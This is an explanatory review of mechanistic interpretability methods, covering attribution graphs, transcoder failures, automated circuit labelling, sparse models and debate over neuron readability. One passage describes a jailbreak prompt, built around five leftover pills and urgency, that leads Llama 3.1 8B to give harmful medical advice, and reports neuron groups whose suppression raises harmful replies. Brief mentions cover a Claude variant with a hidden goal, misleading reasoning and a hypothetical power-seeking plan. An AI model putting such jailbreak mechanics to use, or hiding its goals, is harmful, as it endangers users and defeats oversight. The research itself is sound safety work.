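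Using sparse autoencoders makes edges that pass through MLP layers nonlinear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt under study. An attention score also doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because positions compete with one another for attention. A head may have attended to "Sally" because something lowered the scores of other words, and an analyst still has to search for such effects by hand.

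Other work addresses the same gap. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already traced how individual features help form attention patterns. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes attention with readable rules, in which a pair of features at different positions makes an output feature more or less likely. But as of a 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, nobody had reproduced Anthropic's attention method on openly available models.

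### Error nodes

Kamath and colleagues could only partly explain the multiple-choice answer. The "correct answer" features seemed to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of World War II, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, which prevented further tracing.

In the worst cases, error nodes take up nearly the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for malware that would search a computer for passwords. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. The researchers could see features related to refusal where the model began its reply, but couldn't trace them back to the request because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

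This probably happens because a transcoder learns to imitate the MLP layers on its training text, which rarely includes text like this. A larger transcoder can represent more concepts and leaves less unexplained, though Ameisen and colleagues found diminishing returns as they added features. In the 2025 review, groups working on smaller open models also reported that error nodes were often too common for them to trace the important circuits.

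### Features that stay off

A graph can also omit a step that the transcoder reproduced perfectly. Only active features become nodes, but a model's answer may depend on a feature being inactive.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote replies such as "I can't answer that", and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because his name keeps the "can't answer" features off. Suppose the question alone would give one of these features an input of 5, and the familiar name adds −8. The total of −3 is below the threshold, so the feature's activation is zero and it has no node in the graph. The graph therefore doesn't show the suppression, even though it matters for the answer. This is a serious gap for studying hallucinations, because explaining why a model invents an answer requires knowing what kept these features off.

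Ameisen and colleagues got around the problem by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and another about the invented "Michael Batkin". They looked for features active on at least one of the two prompts, which let them add features to a prompt's graph even if they were inactive on that prompt. This works if the analyst already suspects what might be missing and can write the right comparison. An analyst with no such suspicion has tens of millions of inactive features to consider. The researchers suggest searching for features that would become active if one other feature were removed, but the 2025 review still lists suppressed features as an open problem.

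### How closely the copy follows the original

The graph describes a copy of the model, so its usefulness also depends on how closely the copy matches the original. Without the repairs that analysts make for each prompt, the copy of the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. This test is demanding because one error anywhere in the network can change the output. The test left out tokens that the original predicted confidently, which presumably made it harder, and tokens that the original got wrong, which may have made it easier.

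*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the repairs force an exact match only on the one input they are made for. Researchers therefore learn more by changing a feature and checking whether the effects in the original model agree with the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues did this on 20 prompts, removing features one at a time and recording how much later features changed. They ranked the pairs of features by the graph's influence scores and again by the measured effects. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical order. This is good evidence that the graphs identify many of the right connections, but the intervention technique guarantees part of the agreement, as it did in the Dallas tests. The comparison also ignored signs, so it couldn't detect cases where the graph showed one feature promoting another when it actually suppressed it, or the reverse.

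A broader test gave worse results. The researchers disturbed the original model and the repaired copy in the same way, then compared the resulting changes layer by layer. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over the following layers.

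Larger transcoders did not solve this. They reconstructed the original model's activity better, but the directions of the changes agreed slightly less well and the sizes diverged more. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling causes the divergence in size. The original model adjusts its rescaling when a disturbance makes the residual stream larger, while the copy keeps the old values. Whatever the cause, a claim that one feature affects another many layers later needs more testing than a claim about neighbouring layers.

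### When a transcoder skips steps

A cross-layer transcoder can also reproduce every activation and still misrepresent how the model computed them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this on a toy network with a hand-built circuit.

The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It has to compute whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences. For example, one computes a − b − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so it is active only when a is 1 and b is −1. A neuron in the second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1, and is active only if both pairs differ. The true circuit therefore has two steps, from the inputs to the differences and from the differences to the answer.

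The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but when training pushed hard enough to keep features inactive, it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, in which four features each recognised one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph built from this transcoder would show the inputs leading straight to the answer. In the real network, removing the connection between the two layers breaks the calculation. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps, because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer.

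The training penalty encourages the shortcut. It charges for each active feature according to the feature's activation and the overall size of its outputs, and it measures that size across all layers together. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of N layers has a total size of

√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N

while N separate features, each writing to one layer, have a combined size of N. For two layers, the comparison is about 1.41 against 2. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to another layer adds little to the penalty, while activating a new feature in that layer costs much more. Nothing in the training objective rewards the transcoder for keeping the original's intermediate steps. The researchers propose charging for each layer's output separately, but had not yet trained a transcoder that way.

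The toy example proves that the failure can happen, but not that it is common in language models. A lookup table needs few features when there are only 16 inputs, but ordinary text varies so much that a table for it might need more features than keeping the intermediate steps would.

The paper calls its evidence from language models preliminary. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. This fits the theory, but it could also be because cross-layer transcoders are working as intended, replacing a chain of near-identical features with one early feature.

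In one case, Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The graph from the cross-layer transcoder suggests that the model memorised the passage. The graph from the per-layer transcoders also contains features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these makes the model write "selling" instead. Suppressing them has a similar effect on a licence that the researchers invented, so the features are probably not just part of a memorised licence. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the per-layer transcoders may have added steps that the model doesn't use.

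Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk in 2025. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, a per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this reinforcement. They wrote that the cross-layer account is unfaithful if the original model works the way the per-layer graph shows.

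If the theory is right, cross-layer transcoders mostly err by leaving out steps rather than adding them. An intermediate step that appears in a cross-layer graph is therefore fairly credible. Texas in the Dallas example is especially so, because Arora and colleagues found it without a transcoder. A direct route in the graph is weaker evidence that the model takes one, because the transcoder may have skipped a step. This bias also makes replacement scores harder to compare, since shorter paths tend to score higher whether or not the model uses them.

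### Replications

Participants in an Anthropic fellowship released a version of the method for open models, and EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own. A review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original research, reports that these versions reproduced many of the original findings. On a question about Dallas, Gemma 2 2B activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and there was also a direct route from Dallas to Austin. The method therefore works beyond Anthropic's own models. The replications do less to show how much a graph leaves out, because for most prompts there is no known correct account of the computation to compare it with.

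Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* comes closest to such a check. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had partly worked out how the model does this, and had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which matched the model's tokens 59% of the time, and examined the features that most influenced the answer.

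Many of the features were relevant, and finding them did not require the elaborate experiments behind the earlier result. But the explanation was less tidy than the earlier one. One of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another contributed only when the starting year was exactly 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help decide which number is larger. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and thinks combining several prompts might have removed some of these distracting features.

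The narrow features may also be a product of the transcoder. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in a model. Other researchers have presented evidence that models represent numbers along a kind of helix and add them by a method resembling trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Such a graph can trace how the model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show the model's general method for adding two numbers.

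## How far can automation and clearer units of analysis cut the cost?

A computer can produce an attribution graph in minutes, but a person needs hours to read it. Some researchers try to reduce that time by automating parts of the reading, increasingly with language models. Others trace circuits through units that are easier to interpret.

To analyze a circuit, researchers have to find the heads, neurons or features that affect an answer, and explain what each one does and how they produce the answer together. How much work automation or clearer units save depends on which of these jobs they speed up. Researchers had good software for finding the parts by 2023, but most attempts to automate the explanation of whole circuits are much more recent.

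### Finding the parts

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a program that Arthur Conmy and four colleagues published in 2023, treats a model as a graph of attention heads and MLP layers and works back from the output towards the input. At each connection, it swaps in the signal from a different prompt and measures how far the model's predictions shift. If the shift is below a chosen threshold, it deletes the connection. When the task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

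Testing connections one at a time takes roughly one run of the model per connection. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these runs with an estimate:

change in m ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here m is the measure of the behaviour, a is a part's activation on the original prompt, and a′ is its activation on the other prompt. The derivative ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes for a small change in a. If patching would lower an activation from 3 to 1, and m rises by 0.2 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is −0.4. Two forward runs supply every a and a′, and one backward run supplies every derivative, so three runs cover the whole model. The estimate is exact only if m changes linearly with the activation, and it can be badly wrong for large changes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists many later tracing methods, including attribution graphs, that use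 gradients instead of separate interventions.

Both programs return a list of components but no description of what each one does. ACDC might find that a head in layer 9 matters for choosing "Mary" over "John", but a person still has to discover that the head copies names. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that much of the earlier work on automation focused on finding components, while researchers have largely had to work out the components' roles themselves.

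### Labelling features with probe prompts

A feature's activity on a single prompt is often ambiguous. On the Dallas question, one feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B is most active on the word "is", so it might just detect that word. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured the same feature on five related prompts. It was active on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital". The feature therefore seems to promote the word "capital".

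Their method, first released in November 2025 and revised in June 2026, applies this comparison to a whole graph. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five similar prompts, called probes, about them. A program records where each feature is most active in the probes and assigns it a role by fixed rules. For example, a feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is labeled with that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on small words such as "is" gets the label "say X", where X is a nearby content word. Features with the same role and label become a supernode. Because the rules are fixed, an analyst can look up why a feature is in a supernode and move it.

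For the Dallas question, the program sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-annotated graph for the same prompt scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it contained only 21 features in five supernodes. Graphs that keep more features usually score higher on both measures.

The causal test is more informative. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features labelled for one state, boosted those labelled for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point, the automatic labels redirected the answer to Austin in 40 cases and the human labels in 38. Random features from the same layers never did so, and the features with the most influence in the graph did so in at most 6 cases. The comparison with people is limited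 because only the Dallas graph had human labels, so even in the "human" condition the features to suppress came from the program.

They also ran swaps between all 50 states and on other questions with a hidden middle step.

| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
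| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These success rates are best-case figures, because for each pair of entities the researchers tried seven combinations of feature groups, searched for a better strength if the default failed, and counted the best result. They ran a similar search with the random features, so the gap between the columns is still good evidence that the labels matter. For three of the four kinds of question, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. Suppressing an answer is therefore easy, and an analyst learns much more from steering the model to a particular different answer.

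Graph generation, labelling and grouping take 14 to 24 minutes on one modest processor, excluding the swap tests. This automation replaces much of the sorting, at least for two-step factual questions in one small model. Nobody knows yet whether the rules work for code or dialogue, and the researchers report that the rules don't transfer cleanly to French. They also can't tell whether the poor results on paintings come from their rules, the graph or the transcoder.

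### Grouping neurons by causes and effects

Arora and colleagues released ADAG in April 2026. It groups parts of a model by what causes their activity and how that activity affects the output. In their experiments, the parts are MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the same team had earlier traced the Dallas question by hand.

ADAG computes two lists of numbers for each neuron on every prompt where it matters. One divides the neuron's activity among the words of the prompt, and the other records how much the neuron raises or lowers each likely next token. These lists can reveal causes that an analyst might miss in short snippets of text. Arora and colleagues sampled neurons at random and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

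Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. ADAG measures the similarity of each pair of lists, sets any negative value to zero, and combines the two values with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input × output / (input + output)

Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words, with an input similarity of 0.9, but affect the answer differently, with an output similarity of 0.1. The ordinary average of the two scores is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron promotes Austin and the other suppresses it, the output similarity counts as zero, which makes the combined score zero too. Grouping these two neurons would be little use for an experiment, because their effects would partly cancel when the analyst turned the group up or down.

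Once ADAG has divided the neurons into groups, one language model proposes a description of each group. A second model predicts the numbers in the lists from the description alone, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Arora and colleagues compared automatic descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups that people had already chosen for the Dallas circuit. For causes, the language model averaged 0.77 and the expert 0.78. For effects on the output, the language model averaged 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The language model had an advantage, however, because the researchers used the same scoring to pick the best of 20 automatic descriptions.

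On the Dallas question, ADAG found one group for the capital and another for Dallas and Texas. Llama normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Switching off the capital group changed its top answer to "Texas", while switching off the Dallas and Texas group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect on the top answer when switched off individually.

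A more useful demonstration of ADAG involved a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its training should prevent. The user complains about "ridiculous" advice, mentions five leftover pills and says there is no time to check. In testing, Llama gave harmful medical advice in 28% of its replies. ADAG traced about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. A group of 13 neurons, active on the word "pills", seemed to steer the model towards safe advice. Switching it off raised the share of harmful replies to 88%, though about a fifth of the replies became incoherent. Doubling the activity of another group, which responded to "ridiculous", raised the harmful share to 90%.

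This goes beyond copying a known circuit, since Arora and colleagues didn't start from a human explanation of how the jailbreak works. It also shows where an automatic label can mislead. ADAG labeled another group "urgent medication reminders", and the model gave no harmful advice with that group off. The researchers concluded that the group probably handles instruction-following in general, even though its label and effect seem to point to a medical mechanism. Someone also had to choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals and 20 for the jailbreak.

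### Leaving the sorting to a language model

Patel and colleagues tried the simplest of the three methods. Their program gives GPT-5 mini five passages on which a feature is active and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and GPT-5 mini writes a description of the feature. It then uses these descriptions to group the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and reviews the result. The method costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for a denser one.

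Patel and colleagues compared the automatic groups of features with those in 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick out a member of the group from ten features. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. In another test, it had to identify passages that activate the group, and it scored about 82% for both kinds. By these measures, the automatic groups were at least as coherent as the human ones.

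The program also handled 100 questions that need a middle step, such as the capital of the state or country containing a given city. It found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained features for the step, but the program failed to group them. In the third, the graph had no such features. Patel and colleagues tested the groups by switching them off, which lowered the probability of the correct answer, and by doubling them, which raised it.

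The program did much worse on arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 addition problems. Earlier work had described separate routes for computing the last digit and the rough size of the sum in such problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that referred to any mechanism. Most were named after a digit or symbol in the problem, and many others had names that meant only that a number was likely to come next.

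Yet these arithmetic groups did well on the coherence tests. In the test with ten features, the language model chose correctly 87% of the time. A group labelled "digit 4" can be coherent without explaining how the model adds. The scores from the 15 human-annotated graphs therefore show that the program makes coherent groups, but not that those groups explain the computation. This is perhaps unsurprising, because GPT-5 mini sorts the descriptions without information about which features influence which others or where in the prompt they are active.

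Automated annotation allows searches that nobody would attempt by hand. The researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia this way and had GPT-5.4 rate each one for interesting structure. They then reviewed the ten most promising graphs themselves and found two interesting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork" while features for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water. Its longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to name a river.

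Annotating all 1,000 graphs automatically would cost about $50, at 5 cents each. A person would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours, at one to two hours each. But nobody knows how many interesting graphs the rating step rejected. Its instructions listed structures that researchers had already described, such as hidden middle steps and parallel routes, with published examples and a catch-all category for anything else. A search like this is probably better at finding new cases of known mechanisms than at finding unknown ones.

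### Matching a published explanation

Most tests of these systems measure whether they can recover something people already know. Haklay and colleagues examined this kind of test with an agent, a language model that chooses its own experiments and revises its ideas after seeing the results. They gave the agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, the components of six published circuits, including the one for choosing "Mary" over "John", but not the components' roles. For each component, the agent could look at attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts. It made about 14 tool calls per component, and Claude then grouped components with similar roles.

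Another language model, GPT-5, judged whether the explanations matched the published ones. The agent often came close to the published explanations, but so did a much simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. The test therefore couldn't show whether the extra experiments improved the agent's explanations.

The published answers used to grade agents may be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected that label would score lower, even though its description might be better.

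The agent may also be able to give the answer without running experiments. When the researchers asked Claude about the "Mary" circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed heads by layer and number, along with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. For another task, Claude couldn't recite the paper but guessed a similar mechanism to the published one from the task alone. The agent's work didn't make this obvious, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly used its own terms.

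Haklay and colleagues then mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. Claude's score stayed steady at moderate levels of noise but dropped sharply once more than 70% of each result was scrambled. The score should hardly have changed if Claude were only reciting from memory, so it was using the evidence at least in part. The steady scores at lower levels could mean either that Claude still recognised patterns in the noisy data or that it filled the gaps from memory.

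The same concern applies to the Dallas question, which all three labelling systems used as a test. Even without interpretability papers in its training data, a language model could guess that Texas comes between Dallas and Austin. The annotator in Patel and colleagues' system was also given the prompt and the model's three most likely answers. However, it could form a Texas group only if there were features to put in it. Switching those features off also changed the answer. This makes their capitals result sounder than a match with a published diagram would be, but the question is still easy to label.

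As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They used the size of the change as a distance between heads and scored each proposed grouping with a standard formula:

score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For each head, a is its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

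Across five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the published human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The agent's groupings were better than random ones but usually worse than the human ones. Even the human groupings scored only slightly above zero, so either the heads don't divide as neatly as published diagrams suggest or exchanging weights is a crude way to compare them. The test also doesn't check the labels, so a group of name-copying heads would get the same score if the agent had described them as detecting punctuation.

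### Circuits made of neurons

The other way to save time is to make the parts of a circuit easier to work with. One option is to trace circuits through a model's own MLP neurons, as the ADAG team did for the Dallas question. In early 2026 the team found that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Earlier researchers had avoided neurons largely because they expected neuron circuits to be large and unreadable.

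Tracing neurons requires estimating how much each one contributes to the answer. The method freezes the attention patterns, as attribution graphs do, and also treats each neuron's nonlinear function as a constant multiplier. A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient of the answer's logit, or of the sum of the top few logits.

In many current models, MLP layers also multiply two varying signals, so the method would count some credit twice without a correction. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6. The gradient for the first signal is 3, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6. The second signal's score is also 3 × 2 = 6, which brings the total to 12. The method therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication, which reduces each score to 3 and the total to 6.

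Tracing neurons removes the need to train a transcoder and the risk that the transcoder skipped a step or failed to reproduce part of the model's computation. But it doesn't explain the frozen attention patterns, and every neuron still needs a label.

Neurons may even be harder to label than transcoder features. Patel and colleagues ran their program on both for the 100 questions about capitals. It placed 60% of the transcoder features in groups but only 22% of the neurons. For a question about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept.

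The percentages exaggerate the difference. Patel and colleagues kept about 148 neurons per graph but only about 45 transcoder features, so the neuron graphs included many more low-ranking parts. The program grouped similar numbers of each, about 32 neurons and 27 features per graph. It left 116 neurons per graph ungrouped, compared with 18 features, so an analyst who wants to be sure that nothing important is missing has over six times as many ungrouped parts to check in the neuron graphs.

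### Models trained to have simpler circuits

In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described the more drastic approach of training the model itself to have fewer connections. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream. The researchers forced nearly all the weights to be zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to follow. They then cut each model down to the parts it needed for simple, hand-written tasks, mostly about Python code. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

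One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron signals that a quotation mark is present and another signals whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. A reader can check this mechanism connection by connection.

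But a sparse model needs about 100 to 1,000 times more computing to train and run than an ordinary model of equal ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the roughly 124 million weights in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. A sparse model's circuits also explain only that model, not one a company has already deployed. The researchers tried to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but called the results preliminary.

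### Are most neurons readable?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large models are already easy to read. If he is right, there is less reason to use either transcoders or sparse training. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* notes that he had helped establish the opposite view. In 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that could make sense of only about 2% of the neurons it examined.

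Cammarata's essay begins with a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. The neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as an example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. He now thinks it detects a pointed V shape. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activity in the opposite direction.

His method is largely to look harder for what a neuron's examples have in common. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his advice to describe a neuron without listing groups of nouns. One neuron in a large language model responded to both "pr" and encoded web addresses. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

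Cammarata thinks many neurons respond to one pattern at first and then to related ones as training continues, so he doesn't claim that every neuron has a single narrow meaning. For example, a neuron for "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". In his view, people who explained this by superposition mistook related patterns for a random mixture, and the real obstacles to understanding neurons were poor tools and poor descriptions.

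His main estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open model. About 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main function, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4%. A pole is presumably either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, since the two can respond to different things. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and thinks neurons in larger models are narrower and easier to recognise.

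The contrast between about 2% in 2023 and 90% now is misleading, as thezvi points out, because the two figures don't measure the same thing. A fairer comparison uses only GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the 2023 project interpreted 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. The result is much more uncertain because it depends on what he and his AI tools count as one meaning.

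Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching and now heads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects mainly to this. According to IBTimes UK, he finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thinks several of the essay's examples still have multiple meanings. The "iy" neuron is a good test of the disagreement. Its history connects "iy" to "do it yourself", so Cammarata can call this one job with offshoots. But an analyst tracing a prompt about home repairs needs to know which offshoot was active, and knowing that the neuron began with "iy" doesn't help much.

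Nanda also objects that even if people understand most of what a neuron does, they can't easily guarantee that nothing is missing. In his example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to seize power when active together with a neuron for socks, and correct labels for the two neurons would not reveal the plan.

A label can make a neuron readable, but it only describes when that neuron is active. To understand a circuit, the analyst also has to know what the neuron receives on a given prompt, what it passes on, and how the parts together produce the answer. The labels for the arithmetic groups that Patel and colleagues studied did well in tests of coherence, but almost none described how the model adds.

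Cammarata expects connections to become easier to understand as more neurons are labelled, since explaining one neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. This is plausible, and analysts already use neighbouring features to label difficult ones. But the published extracts support this prediction with examples of neurons rather than finished circuits. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen preliminary, and as of mid-October 2026 a technical paper was still to come.

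People outside interpretability praised the essay much more strongly than those within it. Some OpenAI employees called it historic, while thezvi quotes a commentator who said interpretability researchers mostly thought it was fine. Dean Ball welcomed the essay in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, but also warned that Cammarata could be wrong about the result or what it means.

Cammarata's estimate also has to be reconciled with the neuron graphs from Gemma 2 2B, in which automatic grouping left out nearly four in five neurons. Both results could be right, because Gemma is much smaller than Qwen3-32B, GPT-5 mini was given only five passages per description, and a neuron can have a clear meaning that is irrelevant to state capitals. A direct test would be to label the neurons in an unexplained circuit by Cammarata's method and check whether the labels predict the effects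 of changing those neurons.

### What is left for the analyst

Each approach saves a different part of the work.

| Approach | Work it takes over | Work it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and attribution patching | Finding the parts that affect a behaviour | Explaining what they do |
| Automatic labelling and grouping | Most of the first pass through a graph | Checking labels, connecting the groups and testing the explanation |
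| Circuits made of neurons | Training and storing a transcoder | Labelling the neurons and explaining attention |
| Weight-sparse models | Much of the reading, on simple tasks | Explaining ordinary models |

Nobody seems to have timed an analyst with and without these tools, so any estimate of the hours saved is a guess. The tools may save the most time on prompts that yield no useful explanation. If one graph in four yields a useful explanation and each graph takes an hour and a half to analyze, an explanation takes six hours on average. Suppose automatic labels let the analyst reject each of the three failures after ten minutes. The total then falls to two hours, even if the successful graph still takes an hour and a half.

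That saving depends on the analyst rejecting the right graphs. A vague automatic label, such as "numeric context", can lead the analyst to overlook a useful graph, and automatic labels can also make a poor graph look finished. The experimental tests are additional work. Software can run the swaps and ablations, as it did for the state capitals, where the researchers knew in advance which answer each swap should produce. For an unfamiliar behaviour, someone still has to work out what the explanation predicts and which result would prove it wrong.

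## Which tasks have been analysed, and how were they chosen?

Researchers tested most of the automated tools on state capitals, short sums or the choice between "Mary" and "John", because someone had already explained these tasks at least in part. Few such tasks exist. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the field has advanced largely through detailed case studies of specific behaviours. The table lists the best-known case studies and the strongest additions of 2025 and 2026.

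| Task | Model | Year | Parts of the circuit | How completely explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an earlier pattern (induction) | Two-layer toy models | 2021 | Two kinds of attention head | Down to the weights |
| Naming the indirect object | GPT-2 small (124M parameters) | 2022 | 26 attention heads | Main steps; MLP layers left out |
| Completing a span of years with a later year | GPT-2 small | 2023 | Heads and MLP layers | Main steps; neurons partly |
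| Naming the next argument in Python documentation | Four-layer toy model | 2023 | Attention heads | Main steps |
| Choosing the letter of a multiple-choice answer | Chinchilla (70B) | 2023 | Heads and MLP layers | Last steps only, and partly |
| Adding and subtracting small numbers | Several models of about 6B to 8B | 2023–25 | Heads and MLP neurons | Most of the behaviour, as many rules of thumb |
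| Ten varied behaviours | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed) | 2025 | Features, one prompt at a time | A small part of each computation |
| Closing a quotation and other small coding tasks | Specially trained sparse models | 2025 | Neurons and heads | Connection by connection |
| Making verbs agree with subjects | Llama 3.1 8B | 2026 | About 100 neurons | Enough to control the behaviour |
| Giving harmful advice after a jailbreak | Llama 3.1 8B | 2026 | 20 groups of neurons | Some groups' effects; roles uncertain |
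| Labelling sentences from examples | Three models of 3B to 4B | 2026 | Up to 189 heads | Most steps, in a narrow setting |

The last column is a rough judgement because the studies used different measures. It also shows that researchers could find the relevant parts even in a large model. In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind identified the heads and MLP layers that write the answer letter in Chinchilla, a model more than 500 times as large as GPT-2 small. They had more difficulty explaining what those heads do. They thought the heads tracked an option's place in the list, but this only partly accounted for the heads' behaviour when the options had random labels instead of A to D.

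The row for Claude 3.5 Haiku covers ten behaviours by Anthropic's count, but Ameisen and colleagues count nine case studies. They probably leave out the Dallas question, which Lindsey and colleagues present as an introductory example. The other nine cover rhyming, translation, addition, medical diagnosis, familiar and unfamiliar names, refusals, a jailbreak, misleading written reasoning and the variant of Claude with a hidden goal.

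Many later studies reuse the same tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes giving the "Mary" task to Mamba, a model with 370 million parameters that isn't a transformer. Mamba solves it differently, by shifting each name one position forward and doing the key operations in its 39th layer. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) uses the task in six transformers with up to 7 billion parameters, and cites the known circuit as a reason for choosing it. When GPT-5 recalled this circuit for Haklay and colleagues, it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

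### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification (IOI) because it occurs in natural language and a simple procedure solves it. To complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", one can list the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the remaining one.

The test sentences came from 15 templates, with the two names in either order, filled from a list of 100 first names. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average. That gap makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, since the sentences can also continue with other words. The 79.7% accuracy in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* presumably reflects a stricter test, in which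 the right name must be more probable than every other token.

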